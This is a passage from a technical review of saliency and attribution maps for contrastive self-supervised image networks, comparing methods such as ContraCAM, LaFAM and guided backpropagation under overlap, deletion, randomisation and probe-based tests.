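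The pixel methods also ranked differently in those tests. Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, whereas for the contrastive score SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on four of the five collections. The black baseline image may be one reason, because it is not neutral for a contrastive score. How the maps were processed may also explain some of the difference. A ranking from classifiers is therefore a poor guide to which method suits a contrastive score.

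### Separating the score from the network

On CUB, ContraCAM reached 64.07, compared with 55.52 for a supervised classifier. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, but only the classifier used its labels. This comparison changes both the network and the target score, so Mo and colleagues also added a linear classifier, trained on ImageNet's labels, to the MoCo v2 network that ContraCAM used and drew maps of its class scores.

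| Network and target score | ImageNet | CUB | Flowers | VOC | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, class score | 55.95 | 55.52 | 76.87 | 53.88 | 48.01 |
| MoCo v2, class score | 60.04 | 62.87 | 78.01 | 61.03 | 53.06 |
| MoCo v2, contrastive score | 55.88 | 64.07 | 75.64 | 59.40 | 49.89 |

When both scores use the same network, the class score beats the contrastive score on every dataset except CUB, where it trails by 1.20 points. On ImageNet, it leads by more than four points. Most of ContraCAM's advantage over the supervised classifier therefore comes from the MoCo v2 network rather than from the contrastive score.

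The contrastive score's small lead on CUB depends on the finer grid. The table uses that grid for MoCo v2 but not for the supervised network, whose result on CUB falls to 43.23 with it. At the ordinary resolution, the supervised network gets 55.52 on CUB with the class score, while MoCo v2 gets 63.84 with the class score and 60.33 with the contrastive score. The change of network therefore adds 8.32 points, and the change of score then removes 3.51.

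Mo and colleagues explain the weak supervised result by noting that some CUB birds belong to no ImageNet class, so the classifier does not pick out their important features. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier on MoCo v2 learned the same ImageNet classes and still did well. They also suggest that MoCo v2's stronger image transformations during training make its maps more robust to the change of grid. This may explain why the finer grid lowered the supervised network's score on CUB by 12 points and MoCo v2's class score by only one, but MoCo v2 was already ahead before the grid changed.

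The contrastive score has the advantage of needing no labels. When labels are available, a class score should find objects at least as well in most collections.

These box scores came from a single pass, which gave a mask overlap of only 0.090 on ImageNet-9. The two tests used different networks, images and measures. MaxBoxAccV2 can lower the brightness threshold until the box around a small bright region grows to the size of the object, so the map does not have to cover the whole object evenly.

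### Maps without gradients

Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, use neither a target score nor a gradient. Their map is the plain average of the last layer's $K$ channels,

$$M_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_k A^k_{ij},$$

rescaled and enlarged like a Grad-CAM map. In effect it is Grad-CAM with the same weight on every channel, and it takes one forward pass.

LaFAM was tested on SimCLR and on SwAV, which trains a network to predict the cluster of one view of an image from another view. It was compared with RELAX, an occlusion method that hides random parts of an image and gives more weight to masks that leave the embedding nearly unchanged. It was also compared with Grad-CAM, but only on a supervised ResNet-50.

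The table gives two of their measures, both in percent. The pointing game measures how often the brightest point of the map lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the n brightest pixels that lie on the object, where n is the number of pixels in the object. ImageNet-S is a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

| Network | Method | Pointing game, ImageNet-S | Rank accuracy, ImageNet-S | Pointing game, VOC | Rank accuracy, VOC |
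|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | RELAX | 88.29 | 58.13 | 91.63 | 54.55 |
| SimCLR | LaFAM | 92.14 | 61.44 | 94.68 | 58.73 |
| SwAV | RELAX | 85.47 | 53.64 | 82.73 | 46.40 |
| SwAV | LaFAM | 89.90 | 64.69 | 93.62 | 61.05 |
| Supervised | Grad-CAM | 94.00 | 62.22 | 90.83 | 53.53 |
| Supervised | LaFAM | 90.67 | 59.50 | 91.23 | 53.94 |

LaFAM beat RELAX throughout. On the supervised network, Grad-CAM led by about three points on ImageNet-S, while LaFAM led by less than half a point on VOC. The researchers kept only images whose outlined objects all belonged to one class, which makes the task easier for a map that can't tell classes apart.

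The Tucker saliency maps of Bouayed and colleagues also use only activations, but they weight the channels by the mixture that accounts for the most variation. EigenCAM, an older method, flattens the activation grid into a matrix before finding this mixture. The Tucker version keeps the grid's height and width separate and takes absolute values so that negative contributions count too. A multivector version adds the maps for the other mixtures, giving less weight to those that account for less variation.

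On five self-supervised networks, the mIoU with VOC outlines was 0.21 to 0.26 for EigenCAM, 0.28 to 0.40 for the basic Tucker map and 0.34 to 0.41 for the multivector version. The basic map beat EigenCAM on every network, by 25% to 62%. These figures use a fixed brightness threshold of 0.5, which favours methods that produce brighter maps. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gives examples of methods that brighten more of the object but produce no better boxes when each method uses its own best threshold. Comparing each method at its best threshold would be fairer, and Bouayed and colleagues do examine other thresholds in an appendix.

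### What the gradient adds

A gradient makes the map depend on the chosen target. For example, a photograph might have activations of (6, 0) in its animal half and (0, 4) in its savannah half, where the first channel responds to animals and the second to savannah. LaFAM averages the channels, giving 3 for the animal and 2 for the savannah, so the animal is always brighter in its maps of this photograph. A one-pass ContraCAM map with another animal picture as its only negative marks the savannah instead, because the savannah is the difference between the two pictures. LaFAM's map is therefore better for finding the animal, but it doesn't show what distinguishes the photograph from the negative.

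In photographs with one large subject, strong activations often fall on the object, which is why simply averaging the activations can score so well. The gradient helps more when the relevant region isn't the most active one. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with the average activation on classifiers that detect manufacturing defects. With one EfficientNet, Grad-CAM gave a defective pixel a higher value than an intact one 77.2% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the average activation and 50% for guessing. Grad-CAM did better on all four types of network. With a ConvNeXt, the average activation revealed almost nothing about location, but the Grad-CAM maps were the best of any of the four networks.

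These results come from class scores, whose gradients carry information from labels about what to look for. The gradient of a contrastive score carries information only from the other images in the batch, so it might add less, as the comparison on MoCo v2 suggests. Neither Bouayed and colleagues nor Karjauv and Albayrak tested a contrastive gradient. Scoring a plain average and a one-pass ContraCAM map on the same MoCo v2 network, with the same images and grid, would show how much the contrastive gradient helps to find objects.

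Better localisation can also make a map less useful as an explanation. Karjauv and Albayrak show photographs that a classifier mislabels, where LaFAM marks the correct object and Grad-CAM marks something else. They present this as a strength of LaFAM, and an overlap score would also rank LaFAM's map higher. But Grad-CAM was explaining the class that the network predicted, and someone investigating the error needs to see the region that led to it.

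### Whether a similarity map should cover the object

Sammani and colleagues do not score their heatmaps by overlap with annotated objects, because a model can compare images without locating the whole object. They accept localisation as a test only for classifiers, which they think must locate an object adequately to name it. They say that explanations of similarity rarely cover the whole object in both images, and that a good explanation should connect meaningful parts instead.

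*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-supervised and supervised networks, supports the point about parts. Its method searches for a small region that keeps a chosen output nearly unchanged when everything else is replaced by distorted and blurred copies of the same image. In an example with DINOv2, a self-supervised successor to DINO, a small part of the image was enough to preserve its embedding. If such a region covers 5% of the image and lies entirely on a giraffe that fills 40%, a map that marks exactly this region has an IoU of 0.125 with the giraffe, so a correct map can have a low overlap. This does not prove that a few details are enough for a contrastive model, because the blurred remainder still shows the rough layout of the scene and DINOv2 trains without negatives.

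Trędowicz and colleagues also found that a transformer and a convolutional network often preserved their outputs equally well with different parts of the same image. Accurate maps of the two networks could therefore have very different overlap scores, and the higher score would not mean a better explanation.

Backgrounds raise the same difficulty. Bouayed and colleagues found that Tucker maps of a self-supervised network also marked the crowd in a photograph of a gymnast, and they say the crowd helps the network tell this photograph from others. If they are right, a map that left out the crowd would overlap more with the annotated object but be less faithful. Their evidence is thin. They say that classifiers' maps, by contrast, mark only the gymnast and the beam, but elsewhere in the paper they describe a classifier's map as highlighting the crowd too.

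Sammani and colleagues make too generous an exception for classifiers. A classifier can identify a cow from the meadow around it, and only a faithful map would reveal this. Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 classifiers on photographs and X-rays and found cases where accuracy was high but the attribution maps barely overlapped the marked regions. The networks may have used other parts of the image, or the maps may have been wrong. The marked regions in some X-rays are also tiny, which makes low overlap scores likely. Overlap alone can't distinguish between these explanations for either classifiers or contrastive models.

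Overlap is still a reasonable test of a tool for finding objects. Mo and colleagues use ContraCAM's boxes to crop training images around objects, and for this purpose a box is good if it contains the object, whatever the network relied on. Such a tool should be compared with other ways of finding objects, including those that use a few annotations. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* reports that a simple network trained on ten images per class with boxes scored 65.6 on ImageNet. The best method that learned only from image labels averaged 62.6, even though it had the same annotated images for tuning. Someone who needs boxes may therefore get better results by drawing a few by hand than by refining a heatmap.

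Overlap can test an attribution map's faithfulness only when the user knows in advance where the evidence must be. One way to arrange this is to join several images into a grid and explain a probe's score for a class that appears in only one of them. In an ordinary photograph of a giraffe on a savannah, the outline marks where the giraffe is, but the network may have used the background.

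## Deleting pixels and randomising weights

Overlap with annotated objects does not measure faithfulness, so *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed tests that need no annotation. These tests change the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the target score changes. Other tests change the network's weights and check whether the map changes too. Both kinds come from work on classifiers, and Sammani and colleagues adapted them to pairs of images.

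### Insertion, deletion and average drop

Deletion removes pixels in order of their map value, highest first, and records the target score after each step. If the pixels with the highest values are the ones the score depends on, the score falls quickly, so a small area under the score curve is good. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cow", and we delete the photograph a quarter at a time. With one map's order, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives an area of 0.26. With another map's order, the cow is deleted last and the probability falls to 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, which gives an area of 0.70.

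Insertion does the reverse. It starts from an image with little or no detail and adds the original pixels, those with the highest attribution first, so a large area under the curve is good.

Average drop, which *Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduced, multiplies the image by its map, so that regions with low map values turn dark. If $y$ is the score for the full image and $o$ the score for the masked one, the drop is

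$$\frac{\max(0,\,y-o)}{y},$$

averaged over many images. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a drop of 0.25. A low value is supposed to show that the map kept what the score needs, but a map that keeps the whole image also gets a low value. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with a fake map that is fully bright everywhere except in one corner pixel. On a ResNet-50 classifier, its average drop was 0.38%, compared with 32.99% for Grad-CAM. Deletion exposed the fake map, with a score of 38.06 against Grad-CAM's 17.49, where lower is better.

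### Altering both images or only one

A similarity usually comes with two heatmaps, so each test has two versions. In the simultaneous version, Sammani and colleagues alter both images, each according to its own map, and compare the results. In the conditional version, they alter one image and compare it with the intact other image, then swap the roles and average the two results. Insertion and deletion change 224 pixels per step, so a 224 by 224 image takes 224 steps.

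They ran all six tests on 2,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The five models were Barlow Twins, SimSiam, MoCo v3 (a version of MoCo with a vision transformer as its encoder) and two sizes of SimCLRv2. The target was always cosine similarity. The table shows some of the results for the smaller SimCLRv2, called 1×. "Guided" means the method also uses guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU.

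| Method | Insertion, both altered (higher is better) | Insertion, one altered (higher) | Deletion, both altered (lower) | Deletion, one altered (lower) | Average drop, both altered (lower) | Average drop, one altered (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional occlusion | 0.781 | 0.611 | 0.748 | 0.217 | 0.155 | 0.295 |
| Pairwise occlusion | 0.757 | 0.602 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.371 | 0.612 |
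| Baseline Grad-CAM | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.135 | 0.287 |
| Interaction-CAM (maximum) | 0.795 | 0.627 | 0.778 | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.895 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.931 |
| Input×Gradient, guided | 0.899 | 0.678 | 0.906 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.813 |
| Averaged Transforms | 0.898 | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.929 |
| Averaged Transforms, guided | 0.901 | 0.680 | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.807 |

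Which method is better depends on the measure. Input×Gradient beats baseline Grad-CAM on simultaneous insertion (0.895 to 0.781). It does worse on two measures where lower scores are better, simultaneous deletion (0.895 to 0.764) and, by a wide margin, conditional average drop (0.931 to 0.287). Each method wins three of the six tests.

The winner also changes when the test alters one image (conditional) instead of both (simultaneous). Input×Gradient wins the simultaneous versions of insertion and average drop but loses the conditional ones. On deletion, it loses the simultaneous version and wins the conditional one. The deletion reversal appears in all five models, and the insertion reversal appears in all except MoCo v3.

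### Why the two versions reverse the ranking

In Input×Gradient's six scores, the similarity stays high in every test that alters both images and falls low in every test that alters only one. The average drop is 0.048 when both images are masked, but 0.931 when a masked image is compared with an intact one. This is probably because Input×Gradient maps consist of scattered dots. Multiplying a photograph by such a map turns most of it black, and two nearly black photographs resemble each other. If so, the scores partly reflect how the map damages an image rather than whether it highlights the right pixels.

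If simultaneous deletion replaces every deleted pixel with the same constant, both images end up blank and identical, so their similarity is exactly 1. The curve should fall as evidence disappears, but it ends at its maximum. Sammani and colleagues noticed that these curves change gradually and suggest that the remaining context in the two images is enough to keep the similarity high, which would explain a slow fall but not the rise at the end.

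In the conditional version, the curve ends at the similarity between a blank image and an intact one, which is a more sensible endpoint. This version takes twice the computing time because each image needs its own run.

Baniecki and colleagues extended insertion and deletion to CLIP's image–caption pairs and made the scores easier to interpret. They subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, with the same masking for both, so a random ranking scores zero. They also rescale the similarity to run from 0% for the fully masked pair to 100% for the intact one. A method that ranks pairs of patches and words can choose a new best set at every step instead of adding to the previous one. FIxLIP, their pairwise method, did better on this measure than the gradient-based heatmaps and also found patches and words whose removal raised the similarity.

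Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score in the table gives a rough equivalent, although insertion there starts from a blurred image and deletion does not end in one. With both images altered, Input×Gradient gets 0.895 − 0.895 = 0, so its ranking appears to carry no information. With only one image altered, it gets 0.456, ahead of Grad-CAM's 0.387. The conditional scores, which alter only one image, are therefore the more useful part of these results when insertion and deletion are read together.

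Sammani and colleagues instead average the simultaneous and conditional scores for each measure when they summarise their results. On these averages, the guided version of Averaged Transforms scores best on insertion, and conditional occlusion scores best on deletion and average drop. Averaging hides the reversals, because a very good score on one version of a measure can offset a very bad score on the other.

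### Why plain occlusion scored better than pairwise occlusion

Conditional occlusion covers part of one image. Sammani and colleagues designed pairwise occlusion, which covers random rectangles in both images, to correct a flaw in conditional occlusion. Conditional occlusion still scored better in 25 of 30 comparisons (six tests on each of the five models).

They blame the blocks of equal value in the pairwise maps, because the pixels within a block have no order for deletion. The smallest rectangles cover about 10% of the image, or 5,000 pixels, and deleting that many takes 22 steps. During those steps the order is arbitrary and the curve tends to flatten. Conditional occlusion moves its mask 8 pixels at a time, which produces a finely graded map. A pairwise map could therefore mark the correct region and still score worse.

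This explanation does not cover average drop, which involves no ordering. Pairwise occlusion also did much worse on this metric with SimCLRv2 1×, scoring 0.612 against 0.295 in the conditional version. Part of the cause may be the softmax that the method applies to the similarities, which vary too little for it to separate important rectangles from unimportant ones. If one pair of rectangles leaves a similarity of 0.9 and another leaves 0.5, their weights differ by a factor of only $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5. With 100 random pairs, a pixel's brightness may depend more on how many rectangles covered it than on what they hid.

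Pairwise occlusion scored best on simultaneous deletion with SimCLRv2 1×, at 0.632 against 0.748 (lower is better). This test removes matching evidence from both images, as the method itself does, so the result somewhat supports the original idea.

### Images unlike the training data

Deleting pixels leaves holes, speckles and sharp edges that rarely occur in photographs. The score may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the network responds unpredictably to an unusual image. Deletion can also create shapes that act as false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier might take for a balloon.

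The insertion test starts from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges around the added regions. The deletion test replaces pixels with constant grey or black, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Which attribution method scores best on a deletion test can depend on the fill, the value that replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking changed greatly with the fill. The paper shows that this happens even for a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, which is the pixel's Input×Gradient value. Adding random noise $\xi$ changes it by $w_i\xi$, which depends on the gradient but not on the pixel's value. The paper proves that Input×Gradient is among the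 best methods for the zero fill, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best for the noise.

Insertion rankings changed less because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were very unlike the network's usual inputs. This is worrying because a method can score well by quickly making the image look normal again. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off among the fills they tested, because those that removed more information produced stranger images.

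*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes inpainting, in which a generative model replaces the deleted pixels with plausible content. Picard and colleagues report that inpainting does not remove the trade-off. Even when the altered image looks natural, neither test checks whether the network reached the new score through the same internal computation as the original score, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out.

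SimCLR trains on blurred views, so an insertion test that starts from a blurred photograph may start with much of the similarity already present, although the test's blur is probably stronger than the training blur. The amount of similarity left for the map to explain would then depend on the model's augmentations.

Despite these problems, insertion and deletion remain common, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on them. A high score for such a map is weaker evidence than usual, because the network was trained to score well on the test.

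### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, then recomputing the map after each step and comparing it with the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even as the randomisation destroyed what the upper layers had learned. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. That test has no direct equivalent for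 a self-supervised model, which has no labels to shuffle.

This matters for Sammani and colleagues' results because guided backpropagation produced many of their best scores. In all five models, a guided method scored highest on both versions of insertion. On SimCLRv2 1×, adding guided backpropagation to Input×Gradient raised conditional insertion from 0.558 to 0.678. Averaging over transformations, the new part of Averaged Transforms, changed the score by no more than 0.002. For Barlow Twins, guided backpropagation raised conditional insertion from 0.495 to 0.703, and averaging again made almost no difference.

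Sammani and colleagues ran a randomisation check on seven methods, including the guided version of Averaged Transforms. Their figure shows maps for one pair of images after every third layer. The maps lose their meaning as more layers are randomised, and are blank by about the eighteenth. Sammani and colleagues conclude that all the methods passed.

The check is too small to be conclusive. It relies on judgement by eye and reports no measure of how much the maps changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps this way. In their tests, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of weights had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the image, which puts its structure back into the map. Only a rank correlation that kept the signs showed that the values were no longer related to the original ones. Averaged Transforms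 also multiplies by the image. More recent work measures the change over many images. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, compares the maps for every test image before and after randomisation, using rank correlation and a measure of local structure.

The blank maps might also come from the target score. If the randomised network gives both images nearly the same embedding, the gradient of their cosine similarity is close to zero, so every gradient method, including guided backpropagation, gives a blank map. Occlusion would too, because covering a region would barely change the similarity. The class score that Adebayo and colleagues used does not have this problem. Guided backpropagation could therefore be largely insensitive to upper-layer weights and still give a blank map when the similarity barely changes with the input, so the two results may be compatible.

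Failing the randomisation test does not make a map useless, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the same conflict in classifiers. Guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised the weights, but clearly beat plain gradients, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image. They give two reasons why the randomisation test can mislead:

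- A noisy map passes easily, because two noisy maps have little in common whatever the network has learned. Pure random noise would get an excellent score.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after, so some similarity between the maps is correct.

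*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the test's outcome depends on the task. It found that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The test is best at catching maps that ignore the network altogether, and it can't rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise treats passing as necessary but not sufficient.

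The guided insertion scores could mean that guided backpropagation finds the pixels that matter to a contrastive model, or that edges are good pixels to restore first in any photograph. To tell these apart, researchers could rank pixels using guided maps from a randomised network, or an edge detector, and then run the insertion test on the trained network. If the score stayed near 0.68, the high result would not depend on anything the model had learned.

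### Map scores and classification accuracy

Sammani and colleagues also asked whether models whose maps score well classify images better. They plotted each model's explanation scores against the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe. For the occlusion methods, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the insertion scores and 0.65 with the average-drop scores, which they reversed so that higher meant better.

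These correlations come from only five models. If scores and accuracy were unrelated, five models would still show a correlation of 0.75 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in seven, and 0.65 or stronger about one time in four. For the gradient and activation methods, Sammani and colleagues excluded SimSiam as an outlier, leaving four models. They acknowledge that more models would give a more precise result.

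Differences between the models' similarity scales could also produce a correlation. An insertion score is the area under a curve of similarities, so a model that gives most pairs of images a high similarity will tend to score well with any map. Rescaling each curve between its endpoints, as Baniecki and colleagues do, would reduce this effect.

### Maps after supervised contrastive training

A more controlled comparison of training methods comes from Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained networks with three losses, all of which use labels:

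- Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers.
- The supervised contrastive loss resembles InfoNCE, but treats every image of the same class as a positive.
- The triplet loss compares an image with one positive and one negative. If $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the distances to them, the loss is $\max(0,\,d_+^2-d_-^2+\alpha)$, which reaches zero once the negative's squared distance exceeds the positive's by the margin $\alpha$.

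Arrighi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on a 50-class version of ImageNet-S, five times for each loss. They added a linear probe to the contrastive networks and drew Grad-CAM maps for the class the probe predicted. They also used EigenCAM, which needs no target score.

They measured faithfulness by pixel flipping, a form of deletion, so a lower score is better. For stability, they added slight noise to the image and measured how similar the new map was to the original. They measured spread by the map's entropy, which is lower when brightness is concentrated in fewer pixels. The last measure compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class, and a lower similarity means the maps are more specific to their class.

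| Method and measure | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10: triplet | ImageNet-S: cross-entropy | ImageNet-S: supervised contrastive | ImageNet-S: triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pixel flipping (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Grad-CAM, stability (higher) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM, spread (lower) | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
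| Grad-CAM, similarity between classes (lower) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| EigenCAM, pixel flipping (lower) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| EigenCAM, stability (higher) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| EigenCAM, spread (lower) | 6.15 | 6.00 | 6.05 | 9.66 | 9.40 | 10.04 |

The supervised contrastive loss gave more faithful, stable and compact maps than cross-entropy on both datasets and with both methods. On ImageNet-S, its maps had an entropy of 9.70, equivalent to brightness spread evenly over about 33% of the pixels, compared with 10.20, or about 54%, for cross-entropy. However, its Grad-CAM maps for different classes resembled each other more, with a similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.20 for cross-entropy.

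The triplet loss improved faithfulness on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-S it did worse than cross-entropy with both map methods. Contrastive training therefore does not always produce better maps.

The faithfulness result is also uncertain, because Arrighi and colleagues define the score inconsistently. Their text describes the area under the remaining prediction, which should be small, but their printed formula measures the size of the fall in the prediction, which should be large. If the code followed the formula, the ranking would be reversed. Even if it followed the text, the result may not mean that the maps are better. Arrighi and colleagues suggest that contrastive networks may cope better with unusual images, so pixel flipping may measure their faithfulness more reliably.

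The networks differed in data augmentation as well as loss. The supervised contrastive networks were trained with colour changes and, on ImageNet-S, blurring, while the cross-entropy networks were trained with only crops and flips. Accuracy on ImageNet-S was 89.17% with cross-entropy, 85.85% with the supervised contrastive loss and 82.55% with the triplet loss. A less confident network's deletion curve starts lower, which alone can make the area under the curve smaller.

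These findings may not carry over to models trained without labels, because labels change what counts as a positive. Given a photograph of a cow in a meadow, SimCLR treats photographs of other cows as negatives and can use the meadow to match two crops of the same photograph. With the supervised contrastive loss, the positives include cows in barns and on roads, so the network has to find what cows share across settings. That requirement, which SimCLR lacks, could produce maps that concentrate on a compact region.

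The two kinds of training also arrange their embeddings differently. Supervised contrastive training often makes all images of a class converge on a single point, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025). Zhang, Lu and Xuan (2024) found in *How Does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* that self-supervised contrastive learning forms clusters that are dense only locally, whereas supervised learning forms clusters that are dense overall. Contrastive training can also fail to learn the features that define a class when easier ones are available. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) attributes this to embeddings with too few dimensions and to augmentations that leave the easier features intact. A map of a self-supervised model could therefore be faithful and compact yet highlight something other than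 the object. Training SimCLR, a supervised contrastive network and a classifier on the same images with the same augmentations would show how much of Arrighi and colleagues' result comes from the contrastive loss and how much from the labels.

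## Maps drawn through a trained classifier

Researchers often get a class score from a contrastive encoder by training a probe on its frozen output. They then explain the probe's score for a class such as "cow". This method also bypasses the projection head.

The drawback is that the map depends on both the encoder and the probe. Gairola and colleagues measured the probe's influence by keeping each encoder fixed and training the probe with two different losses. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual choice, uses class probabilities that must sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Changing the loss sometimes moved the heatmaps from about half right to almost entirely right on a measure called the grid pointing game.

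### The grid pointing game

The test joins photographs of different classes into one large image and explains the score for one of those classes. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, define the localisation score of photograph $i$ in an $n\times n$ grid as

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{q\in x_i}M^+(q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\sum_{q\in x_j}M^+(q)},$$

where $M^+(q)$ is the map's value at pixel $q$ if that value is positive, and zero otherwise. If the positive values add up to 6 in the cow's cell and to 4 in all the other cells, the score is 60%. Gairola and colleagues use 3×3 grids, where a map spread evenly over the image gets 11.1%.

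The grid needs no hand-drawn outlines, and it doesn't penalise a model for using context, because the cow and its meadow lie in the same cell. A high score therefore shows only that the map separates one photograph from the others, not whether the model relies on the cow or the grass.

### Identical predictions, different heatmaps

A linear probe gives class $k$ the score $s_k=w_k\cdot h+b_k$, where $h$ is the encoder's output, $w_k$ a list of weights and $b_k$ a constant called the bias. For Input×Gradient, the map of this score is a weighted sum of the maps of the individual features:

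$$M(s_k)=\sum_i w_{k,i}\,M(h_i).$$

The encoder produces the feature maps, and the probe determines how to mix them, including which features appear in the heatmap and with which sign. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, a probe on a ResNet-50 has about two million weights, only about 8% of the whole network.

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_k=e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Adding one vector $\delta$ to the weights of every class changes each score by $\delta\cdot h$. This multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{\delta\cdot h}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same for every image. The heatmaps do change, because each class's map gains the same extra map, $\sum_i\delta_i M(h_i)$.

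This example reuses the activations from the giraffe example, but the left region now shows a cow, with activations (4, 0), and the right region shows a meadow, with activations (0, 4). Their average is $h=(2,2)$. The table compares two probes without biases. The second probe has the same weights as the first, except that (−1, 2) is added to the weights of both classes.

| | First probe | Second probe |
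|---|---|---|
| Weights for "cow" | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Weights for "bus" | (−1, 0) | (−2, 2) |
| Scores for "cow" and "bus" | 2 and −2 | 4 and 0 |
| Probability of "cow" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Cow" map, cow half | 2 | 0 |
| "Cow" map, meadow half | 0 | 4 |

The two probes agree on every photograph, but the first probe's map marks the cow and the second's marks the meadow. Both maps are calculated correctly. Grass raises the second probe's score for "cow", but it raises the score for "bus" by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

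Gairola and colleagues report such a pair of probes on a real network. The two probes make identical predictions, but one probe's maps score 65.7% on the grid and the other's score 11.9%, barely above the score of an evenly spread map.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on the image classifier VGG19. After a small modification that preserved the model's final outputs, Grad-CAM maps of the class scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, regardless of its content.

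Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, describe this freedom in terms of the maps. They use HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose values add up to the class score when the classifier is linear and has no bias. Adding any single grid of numbers to every class's HiResCAM map leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. However, a probe can't vary that grid independently for each image, because it has only one $\delta$ for all of them.

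### Explaining a difference between classes

The common map cancels if the target score is the difference between two class scores. In the example, "cow" minus "bus" has weights (2, 0) in both probes, so both maps give 4 to the cow and 0 to the meadow. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) builds Grad-CAM maps from such differences to protect against models trained to produce misleading heatmaps.

With many classes, the user must decide what to subtract. Setpal and Liu subtract either one competing class's map or the average map of all classes. Another option gives more weight to the classes that compete most strongly with the target $t$:

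$$M_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_sM_s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{s_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s_k}}.$$

For most gradient methods, this weighted map equals the map of the softmax probability up to a scale factor. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested it on a classifier of bird species. They selected photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, then blurred everything except the regions a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for that species. The second species' probability relative to the leading one rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the weighted map, so the weighted map was much better at finding what favours one species over the other.

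In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) found that maps of the softmax output did worse than maps of the class score. They deleted one patch of an image at a time and checked whether a map ranked the patches by the resulting fall in the class score. Such a test favors maps of the output it measures, here the class score, so this result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one obtained by measuring probabilities.

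### Why binary cross-entropy removes the freedom

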